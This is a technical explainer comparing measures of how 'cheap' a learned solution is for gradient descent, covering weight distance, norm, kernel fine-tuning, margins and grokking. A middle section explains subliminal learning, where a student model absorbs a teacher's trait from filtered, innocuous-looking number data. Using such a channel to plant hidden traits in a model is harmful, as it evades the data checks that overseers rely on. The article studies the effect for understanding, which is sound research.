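# Competing measures of how cheap a learned solution is for gradient descent

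## Why many solutions fit the data, and five meanings of "cheapest"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs fit a set of data. Developers train most large networks first on a broad body of text or images (pretraining), then on a smaller dataset or a reward signal (fine-tuning). Usually, many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Here, a solution means one such setting together with its behaviour on those other inputs.

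People often predict that training will produce the "cheapest" solution, which can mean at least five things: the smallest move from the pretrained weights, the smallest weights, the shortest description, the fewest training steps, or the fewest training examples. Different measures can favor different solutions.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small corrections. At each step the program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a short survey, writes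 the update as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, or step size.

A language model's pretraining loss measures how well it predicts the next piece of a text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this can demand a lot, since a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Fine-tuning can then use either labels or reward. With labels, each example comes with the right answer, and the loss compares the model's output with it. With reward, there is no answer to compare against, so a scoring function assigns a number to each output the model produces, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

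Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that pulls them all slightly towards zero during training. This preference for small weights is explicit, meaning that someone wrote it into the training procedure.

### Two features that always coincide

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, ran a simple experiment that can serve as the running example. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, film reviews to continue, each with a rating out of ten at the start. If the rating was above six, they rewarded text with positive sentiment; otherwise they rewarded negative text. The rating is the intended feature. Some prompts also had the word "review" before the rating, and that word is the proxy. It doesn't affect the reward, but in the basic version of the experiment it appeared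 in exactly the training prompts that had a high rating.

Prompts therefore come in four kinds, but training contained only those with both features and those with neither. A rule based only on these two features assigns an output to each of the four kinds. Training determines two of these outputs and leaves the other two free, so four different rules earn full reward.

| Rule | Both features | Neither | Proxy alone | Intended feature alone |
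|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if the rating is high | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Positive if "review" appears | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| Positive only if both hold | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Positive if either holds | positive | negative | positive | positive |

Each of the first two columns has the same entry in every row, so neither more training prompts of those two kinds nor a test on fresh prompts drawn the same way can reveal which rule the model learned. Only prompts on which the features conflict can do that, and one kind of conflicting prompt may not be enough. Prompts with the proxy alone rule out the second and fourth rows but do not distinguish the first from the third. When Cruz and colleagues added such prompts to training, the models generally did better on prompts of that kind, but results on prompts with the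 intended feature alone were mixed, roughly as one would expect if something like the third rule was still available.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those predictors generalise differently elsewhere. The same thing happens with agents in simulated worlds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a maze in which a mouse should find cheese, with the corner of the maze as the proxy goal. Every training method compared scored well on levels where the cheese is in the corner, and failures appeared only on levels where it is elsewhere.

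Training won't necessarily find a proxy that fits the data. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a model can learn to pursue the wrong goal only if some proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it later, but the existence of such a proxy is not sufficient. The outcome also depends on which solutions the model and the training algorithm favour.

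### Representing a feature and using it

A network represents a feature if the feature can be read off its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the feature is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network's behaviour depends on it.

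*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case where a fine-tuned model fails to use information that the pretrained model encodes. Probes can recover who did what to whom from the activations of BERT, a pretrained language model, with over 90% accuracy. Yet a model fine-tuned from BERT concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words.

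Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested more systematically whether a model represents a feature and whether it uses it. They studied 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. They first tested whether each version could classify sentences by a given feature when nothing competed with it. Most versions could do this for most features, including grammatical ones. They then used ambiguous tasks, in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. In one, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". Nearly all the versions still tended to follow the surface feature. Only the version with the most pretraining consistently leaned towards grammar, and even it followed the surface feature much of the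 time. So a network can represent both features, and this doesn't determine which one it will use.

The choice matters because of a claim about concept reuse: a network that already represents a concept will fit new training data by connecting its behaviour to that concept rather than by building a new one. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) sketched how a system trained on imperfect data about what people want might, as a result, rely on a model of human values it already had. Marks and colleagues hold that training after pretraining mainly selects and refines characters the model has already learned to simulate.

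### Implicit bias

When several solutions fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one training finds. Implicit bias is the preference that comes from the training procedure itself, with no explicit penalty on the other solutions. The smallest useful example has two weights, and Zhao (2026) works through most of it in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and label 1. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ has zero loss.

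Gradient descent starting at (0, 0), with steps small enough to converge, ends at (0.2, 0.4). Every gradient in this problem is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights move only along that direction, which is perpendicular to the line of solutions. The endpoint is therefore the nearest solution to the start. If the weights start at (1, 1), as they might after some earlier training, they end at (0.6, 0.2) for the same reason. That solution is about 0.89 away from (1, 1), while (0.2, 0.4) is 1 away.

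With a very small weight decay penalty and enough training, the weights end close to (0.2, 0.4) wherever they started, because the penalty depends only on their distance from zero.

Changing how the program stores the weights also changes the endpoint. Suppose each weight is the square of a trainable number, and those numbers start very close to zero. Zhao shows that gradient descent with tiny steps now approaches (0, 0.5), even though the data and the loss are the same as before. Weights near zero move slowly when stored this way, which leads to a solution that leaves out one input. On the new input (1, 0), the three endpoints predict 0.2, 0.6 and 0.

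The learning rate can also affect which solution gradient descent finds. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) quantifies this effect in networks slightly more complicated than this one. Much less is known about realistic networks. Vardi's survey described the implicit bias of ResNets, a common family of image networks, as not well understood, and Zhao warns against assuming that every network implicitly minimises some simple norm.

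The bias also operates when one feature predicts the labels better than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the labels, even though a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

### The five measures

Each proposal about what gradient descent prefers comes with a quantity that measures "cost". That quantity means nothing until a reference point and certain other things are fixed.

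| Measure | Unit | Reference point | What must be held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance: size of the change from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights | The scale of the weights; Euclidean length unless another metric is named | The pretrained weights | The pretrained network, the metric, the way the program stores the weights, and which weights count |
| Weight norm: size of the weights measured from zero | The scale of the weights | Zero | The norm, the way the program stores the weights, and the scale of the outputs |
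| Description length: bits needed to specify the solution | Bits | A code | The code, the numerical precision, and whether the code takes the pretrained network as given |
| Step count: gradient updates needed to reach a stated loss | Updates | An optimiser | The optimiser, learning rate, batch size, starting weights, data and target loss |
| Sample count: distinct examples needed to reach a stated accuracy or to separate two solutions | Examples | A data distribution | The distribution, the training procedure, the starting weights and the target |

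Careless comparisons go wrong in the last column. In the two-weight problem, (0.2, 0.4) has a norm of about 0.45 and (0, 0.5) has a norm of 0.5, so the first is smaller. If we instead measure the norms of the trainable square roots, they are about 0.77 and 0.71, so the second is smaller, even though the two functions haven't changed.

Distance, weight norm and description length are properties of a finished solution, so anyone with the two sets of weights and an agreed code could calculate them without knowing how training went. Step count and sample count are properties of the learning process, and the finished weights may not reveal them. For example, suppose gradient descent starts from zero on the two-weight problem, with half the squared error as the loss. Learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 both lead toward the same solution, but at 0.1 the error halves at every step and falls below 0.001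 in 10 steps, while at 0.01 it shrinks by 5% a step and takes 135 steps to reach the same target.

Prequential code length doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it. Like the description length of a solution, it is measured in bits, but it is the length of a code for the labels and depends on how quickly a particular learner improves. Lovering and colleagues use it to measure extractability, or how easily a probe reads a feature from the pretrained network.

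Weight settings that produce the same behaviour can also differ in cost. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten therefore leaves the network's function the same, a standard fact that Lippl and Lindsey (2023) note in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this change raises its norm from about 1.4 to about 10. "The cost of the proxy solution" therefore has to mean something like the lowest cost among all the weight settings that behave that way, and gradient descent may not reach that setting.

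### Predicting an outcome in advance

Predicting which solution gradient descent will learn requires measuring every candidate before the run. Measuring how far the weights moved afterward, and calling the result the cheap solution, only describes the solution that was learned. The choices in the table's last column also have to be made before the run, because someone who can pick the code after seeing the result can make almost any solution the shortest. The prediction then has to be tested on inputs where the candidates give different outputs.

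For the two-feature example, one could train one copy of the pretrained model on data where only the rating predicts the reward and another on data where only the word "review" does, then compare how far each copy's weights move or how many steps each takes. The comparison is still indirect, since neither dataset is the ambiguous one, and training on one feature alone may lead to a solution that training on the ambiguous data would never reach.

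Lovering and colleagues did something similar with extractability. In their experiments on synthetic data, they trained one classifier to detect the proxy and another to detect the intended feature, updating all the weights. They then used the ratio of the two code lengths to predict which feature a model would use when both were available. The ratio correlated with the models' later behaviour. In a summary of the work, Lovering adds that the study has not established that the relationship is causal, and suggests testing this by changing how extractable a feature is through intermediate training, then fine-tuning the model to see whether its choice of feature changes too.

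## Distance from the pretrained weights

The argument for distance starts from a theorem that generalizes the two-weight result. If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, gradient descent ends at the fit nearest to its starting point, which in fine-tuning is the pretrained weights. Large networks aren't linear in their weights, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. So if fine-tuning needs only a small change, it should also end close to the nearest fit.

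### The nearest fit in a linear model

If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs and the vector $y$ holds the targets, the model's outputs are $X\theta$. With half the summed squared error as the loss, the gradient is $X^T(X\theta - y)$. This is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total movement after any number of steps is $X^Tc$ for some vector $c$.

Let $r = y - X\theta_0$ be the initial errors, and let $K = XX^T$ be the kernel matrix, which holds the dot product of every pair of training inputs. Suppose that no training input is a combination of the others, so that $K$ has an inverse and an exact fit exists. If the steps are small enough to converge, the final weights fit the data, which requires $Kc = r$. Therefore

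$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + X^TK^{-1}r$$

Any other fit differs from $\theta_\infty$ by a vector $d$ with $Xd = 0$. This $d$ is perpendicular to every training input, and so to the whole movement. By Pythagoras, the other fit's squared distance from $\theta_0$ is the squared length of the movement plus $|d|^2$, which makes $\theta_\infty$ the nearest fit. Its squared distance is

$$|\theta_\infty - \theta_0|^2 = r^TK^{-1}XX^TK^{-1}r = r^TK^{-1}r$$

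We can calculate this before training. It is small when the initial errors lie mostly along eigenvectors of $K$ with large eigenvalues, which roughly means that the inputs share a strong feature that varies with the errors. This is the best argument that distance explains why fine-tuning would rely on features a network already has.

Now suppose a model has output $3a\theta_a + b\theta_b$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1 and are equal in every training example, and the target is $a$. As in the film-review experiment, the two features can't be distinguished using the training data. The factor of 3 makes $a$ the stronger feature, since changing $\theta_a$ moves the output three times as far as the same change to $\theta_b$. Both kinds of training example impose the same condition, $3\theta_a + \theta_b = 1$, so we need only one, and $K$ is the number $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$.

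At (0, 0) the error is 1, and gradient descent moves the weights by (3, 1)/10 to (0.3, 0.1). When $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the output is 0.8, so the model follows $a$. Suppose instead that pretraining left the weights at (−1, 1). The output for $a = b = 1$ is −2 and the error is 3, so gradient descent moves the weights by (0.9, 0.3) to (−0.1, 1.3). On the same conflicting input, the output is now −1.6, so the model follows $b$.

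| Fit | Weights | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (−1, 1) | Output when a = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a only | (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Uses b only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nearest to (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.8 |
| Nearest to (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 1.3) | 1.30 | 0.95 | −1.6 |

The fit with the smallest weight norm is (0.3, 0.1) wherever training starts, so from (−1, 1) distance and weight norm predict opposite behaviour.

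In both cases gradient descent ends at a mixture of the two features, and the second mixture gives $a$ a slightly negative weight. Comparing the distances to the two pure rules happens to predict correctly which feature wins in this problem, but the prediction depends on which rules we list. If we add nineteen more features exactly like $b$ and start from zero, the rule that uses only $a$ is still 0.33 away, and each rule that uses just one of the twenty weak features is 1 away. Yet when $a$ conflicts with all twenty, the output has the sign of the weak features, because together they receive 20/29 of the correction.

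### When the model is not linear

How much of this holds in a nonlinear model depends on the Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each training output changes with each weight. In the linear model it is $X$, which is constant. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, assume that in a ball around the starting weights the Jacobian varies by a limited amount and its singular values stay between two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to movement in different directions. Under these assumptions, they prove that gradient descent fits the data perfectly and travels at most $4\beta/\alpha$ times the distance to the nearest fit. With smaller steps, the factor falls to $\beta/\alpha$.

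So gradient descent takes nearly the shortest path if the Jacobian behaves well, which answers the question in the paper's subtitle. This may not be precise enough to predict behaviour. From (−1, 1) in the example above, the fit that follows $a$ is only 1.67 times as far away as the fit that follows $b$, so a guarantee with a factor of 2 would allow either.

The conditions are also demanding. More training examples make $\alpha$ smaller and $\beta$ larger, and they increase the radius over which the Jacobian has to meet the conditions. The paper's theorem for neural networks covers one hidden layer, trains only the first layer's weights, and applies only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe a huge gap between this result and practical use. They also trained a small image network on 500 or 5,000 handwritten digits. For most of training,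 the error fell linearly as the distance from the starting weights grew, and it levelled off earlier with 5,000 digits. This supports the claim of a direct route, but the networks started from random weights, and the experiment measured how far they moved, not the distance to the nearest fit.

Lippl and Lindsey derive the smallest squared distance that the weights must move in a ReLU network with one hidden layer when the outgoing weights are reset before fine-tuning. This distance depends on the size of each unit's contribution and on the angle between its incoming weights before and after fine-tuning. By this measure, reusing a feature takes a smaller change than building one. Suppose that fine-tuning needs a contribution of size 1 in a certain input direction and the outgoing weights start at zero. If a unit with incoming weights of length 1 already points that way, the squared distance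 is about 0.67. It is 2 for a unit with zero incoming weights, and 3 for a unit of length 1 that must turn from a perpendicular direction.

Lippl and Lindsey note that gradient descent finds this smallest change in shallow linear models but not in general, and they use the smallest change as a heuristic. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes solvable networks in which gradient descent's implicit penalty depends on the scale of the initial weights and need not be distance.

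### Fine-tuning in the kernel regime

In the kernel (or lazy) regime, the linear derivation applies to a real network almost unchanged. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define it by two conditions. Each change in the output must be close to what a linear approximation predicts, and the gradient of the output on any given input must stay about the same throughout training. Those gradients then play the part of the inputs in $X$, and the kernel matrix has entries

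$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

Two inputs have a large entry if the same small weight change moves the output on both.

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They posed each task as filling in a blank, for instance adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". On 12 of the tasks, a kernel calculated from the pretrained weights consistently achieved at least 90% of fine-tuning's score. Eight of those 12 tasks also met both conditions for kernel behaviour.

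With 16 examples per label, fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent scored 89.0% on one sentiment task and the kernel scored 88.3%. On a task of classifying questions by type, fine-tuning scored 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. The prompt for the question task was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do. These results fit the paper's theorem that a very wide model will show kernel behaviour if pretraining has already brought it close to solving the task as prompted.

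Eight out of 14 tasks is a good result for such a simple approximation, but the test for linearity was lenient, since a task passed if the approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and studied one model with little data. They also found a news classification task that the kernel could solve even though fine-tuning with the optimiser Adam left the kernel regime, apparently because the best-scoring learning rate was too large. So training may not stay near the pretrained weights even when a task has a good solution there.

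The distance also depends on the loss function. The derivation above used squared error, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. In the kernel regime, the movement is still a weighted sum of gradients, but no finite weights reach zero loss, so the distance depends on when training stops.

### Subliminal learning

A more surprising argument for distance comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), by Nief, Fu and colleagues, the experimenters tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect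 when the teacher and student came from the same model, and reported negative results when the two were initialised independently.

Their theorem concerns a single step, and we can get its core from the parts we already have. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the student's training inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. With squared error, the student's first step is $\Delta_S = \eta J^TJ\Delta_T$, and so

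$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,|J\Delta_T|^2 \ge 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher to first order, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with the trait. The student moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change left its outputs on those inputs the same. If the two start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and this result no longer follows.

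The teacher's weights fit the teacher's outputs exactly, so they are one solution to the student's training problem. If the student trains to convergence in the kernel regime, it stops at the solution nearest its starting weights, so its weight change includes only the part of $\Delta_T$ that affects the training outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything like this for a whole training run, since the Jacobian may change once the weights have moved far enough.

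In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the longer run by repeating a smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten digit outputs. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the extra outputs change only because they share hidden layers with the others. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

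The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, although its average cosine with the digit-classification gradient was under 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well. So a student can match those outputs without learning to classify digits, but ordinary training finds a solution that does both. The effect depends on a small bias that adds up over many steps.

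The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and among those students the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started pretraining from different random weights and seen the data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Pairs with the same initial random weights but a different data order fell in between, at 47% and 6.0 points. Only the first kind of pair meets the theorem's premise, because pretraining on data in a different order leads to different weights at the start of fine-tuning.

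A distance account predicts the steep drop, but some transfer remains without shared weights, and the drop was much smaller in OLMo, a second family of models. Some of the signal may lie in the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, which preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of a Pythia model and 5–36% in OLMo.

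### Which distance?

The main objection is that distance depends on how a network stores a function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to flatness, the idea that good solutions lie in wide valleys of the loss, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, but it applies equally to distance. Rescaling ReLU layers by a factor of ten, as described earlier, changes no output, yet it moves the weights of a single unit with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1 by a distance of about 9.

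The rescaling also changes what the network learns from a new example, even though the two pretrained versions behave identically. Suppose that the unit must raise its output on the input (1, 1) from 1 to 1.3. In the original version, gradient descent with tiny steps moves the weights a distance of about 0.16, changing all three by similar amounts, and the output on the new input (0, 1) rises from 0 to about 0.10. In the rescaled version, with incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weight 0.1, the weights move only 0.03, almost entirely in the outgoing weight, and the output on (0, 1) stays below 0.0001.

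This rules out the claim that fine-tuning finds the behaviour closest to the pretrained behaviour, if "closest" refers to weights. Dinh and colleagues argue that we want to control the change in a model's behaviour, which suggests measuring change in outputs instead. But the example also supports measuring distance in weights, because the rescaling changes where gradient descent ends up, and a measure that predicts this endpoint has to change too. In each version, the nearest fit, measured in the weights as stored, correctly predicts what happens on (0, 1).

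The same defence applies when the optimiser changes. Suppose that the program multiplies each gradient by a fixed, symmetric, positive definite matrix $P$ before taking a step. The linear derivation still works, except that training now minimises

$$(\theta - \theta_0)^TP^{-1}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

among the fits. Weights that take larger steps are cheaper to move. In the ReLU example, rescaling has the same effect as making the first layer's steps 100 times smaller and the second layer's 100 times larger in the original network. The reply to Dinh and colleagues is thus to measure distance in the metric that the optimiser uses.

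That metric is harder to find for Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam's early steps by keeping only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. In the two-feature example, gradient descent goes from (0, 0.4) to (0.18, 0.46), which gives an output of 0.08 when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the model follows $a$. Small steps that use only the sign go from the same start to (0.15, 0.55), which gives −0.1, so the model follows $b$. This second endpoint is the nearest fit if distance means the largest change in any single weight. Later in training, Adam's scaling depends on the gradients from earlier steps, so nobody can write down its full metric before the run.

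These choices may matter a lot in subliminal learning, although the results conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that plain SGD reached a similarly low loss to Adam but didn't pass on the trait. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. In a linear model, the learning rate can't change the endpoint as long as training converges, so either some of these runs stopped before converging or the linear model doesn't describe them.

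The choice of trainable weights raises a similar problem. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small added matrix of limited rank. Malladi and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime with SGD, LoRA of sufficiently high rank has about the same kernel as training all the weights, so it should reach about the same solution. Nief and colleagues instead found that the results depended strongly on rank. A student's preference for wolves rose from a baseline of 9% to 50% at rank 32, then fell to 10% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues report transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Euclidean distance over all the weights doesn't explain why a preference for cats transfers best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64.

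## Size of the weights

Unlike distance, the weight norm doesn't depend on where training starts. If training favours the smallest weights that fit the data, two networks with different histories should end up behaving the same way, given the same data and enough time. Weight decay is the main reason to expect training to favour small weights, but training on cross-entropy can have a similar effect without a penalty on the weights.

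### Weight decay and maximum margins

With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, training minimises $L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$, so a step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

The factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ shrinks every weight at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient of the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. Weights that don't help fit the data therefore shrink toward zero. Among solutions that fit equally well, the one with the smallest weights has the lowest total loss, as in the two-weight example.

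Suppose a network is trained with cross-entropy, the sign of its output gives the predicted class, and the labels are 1 and −1. The margin on an example is the output times the label, and the margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, so the weights keep changing after the network classifies every example correctly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved where this leads for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers.

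A homogeneous network can raise its margin just by growing, so Lyu and Li divide the margin by $|\theta|^L$. They show that a smoothed version of this normalised margin never falls once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. The direction of the weights then approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min \tfrac{1}{2}|\theta|^2 \quad \text{subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example}$$

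The smallest weights with a margin of 1 also have the largest normalised margin, so these are two descriptions of the same solution.

The theorem requires small steps and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. In a linear model, a point that meets the first-order conditions is the smallest solution, but in a deep network it may not be. The weights also grow without limit, roughly as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so the solution is small only relative to its margin.

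This process can be very slow. When Lyu and Li trained image networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. The two-feature example from the last section shows why. The output is $3a\theta_a + b\theta_b$, and $a$ and $b$ both equal the label in training. Suppose training now uses cross-entropy and starts at $(-1, 1)$. Every gradient is a multiple of $(3, 1)$, so the weights are always $(-1, 1) + s(3, 1)$ for some $s$. As $s$ grows, their direction approaches $(3, 1)$, the maximum-margin direction. When the features conflict, the model follows $b$ until $s$ reaches 0.5 and follows $a$ after that.

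With a learning rate of 0.01, the model classifies the training examples correctly after about 30 steps and begins to follow $a$ after about 250. If it starts at (−2, 2) instead, these take about 50 and 4,100 steps, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. The starting weights don't affect the final direction, but the number of steps before the model begins to follow $a$ grows roughly exponentially with their size.

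### Circuit efficiency

The clearest test of weight norm comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied it mainly in small transformers that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It can memorise those pairs or learn a trigonometric algorithm that works for every possible pair. In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss only started to fall at around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

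Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for the internal mechanism that implements either method. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits, the raw scores for the possible answers, with the same weight norm. Cross-entropy rewards large logits and weight decay penalises large weights, so training can lower the total loss by moving norm from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one. They argue that three ingredients are enough for grokking:

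- The network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that fit the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

The memorising circuit therefore appears first, and the generalising one replaces it only after further training under weight decay. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits and gradient descent learned how strongly to use each. The simulation showed grokking when all three ingredients were present. The test loss stayed high when they made the generalising table less efficient, and fell immediately when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

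The less efficient circuit doesn't have to disappear. In the simulation, using a circuit with strength $w$ takes a norm of $Pw^{1/\kappa}$, where $P$ is its norm at full strength and $\kappa$ plays the part of the number of layers. For a fixed total strength, the lowest penalty therefore minimises

$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}$$

where $G$ and $M$ stand for generalising and memorising. With the values that Varma and colleagues used for grokking ($P_G = 1$, $P_M = 2$ and $\kappa = 1.2$), the generalising circuit ends up eight times as strong as the other. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, it gets all the strength. So a preference for small weights can produce either one rule or a mixture, depending on how outputs grow with the weights.

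Varma and colleagues derived a prediction from efficiency by considering the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should need a larger weight norm as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit already handles new examples. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should be more efficient. They measured the two kinds of circuit separately, using random labels to get networks that could only memorise, and large datasets to get networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. As predicted, for a given logit size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when the dataset was larger, and the generalising ones didn't.

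They then predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the algorithm goes back to memorising if training continues on a subset of the data below the critical size. Test accuracy did drop sharply to near zero once the subset was small enough. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay hardly affected the final accuracy, since it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

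Ungrokking is a small case of fine-tuning in which distance and weight norm make different predictions. The network already classifies every example in the fine-tuning subset correctly, so distance predicts no change in its behaviour. The network instead switches from a solution that works on all inputs to one that works only on the subset, as weight norm predicts.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network might settle on a mixture with middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allowed it but didn't require it. In their example, test accuracy rose to 83% late in training. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended in this state, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. Random variation between runs makes it hard to match the two circuits' efficiencies, which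 may explain why so few runs ended this way.

Weight norm doesn't fully explain these results, because the starting weights also mattered. A network that had already learned the algorithm kept about 70% test accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues concluded that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified.

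### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can also grok with no weight decay, which this explanation doesn't cover. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular addition using squared error and plain gradient descent. It grokked while its weight norm was rising. They propose that the network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits the training data as well as it can with its initial features, and generalises later, when those features change. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant keeps it in the kernel regime for longer. In their experiments, which included handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer, a large constant lengthened the delay before generalisation and a small one removed it. On this account, large initial weights delay generalisation because they make the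 network behave more like a linear model.

This shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. It is weaker evidence against efficiency, which concerns the norm that different solutions need for the same training loss. Kumar and colleagues compared the final weights with the initial weights, and a memorising solution that fit equally well might have had an even larger norm. They also accept that weight decay can help, perhaps by pushing the network out of the kernel regime. Their transformer, trained with weight decay, left that regime early and still grokked, so they describe their mechanism as sufficient but not necessary.

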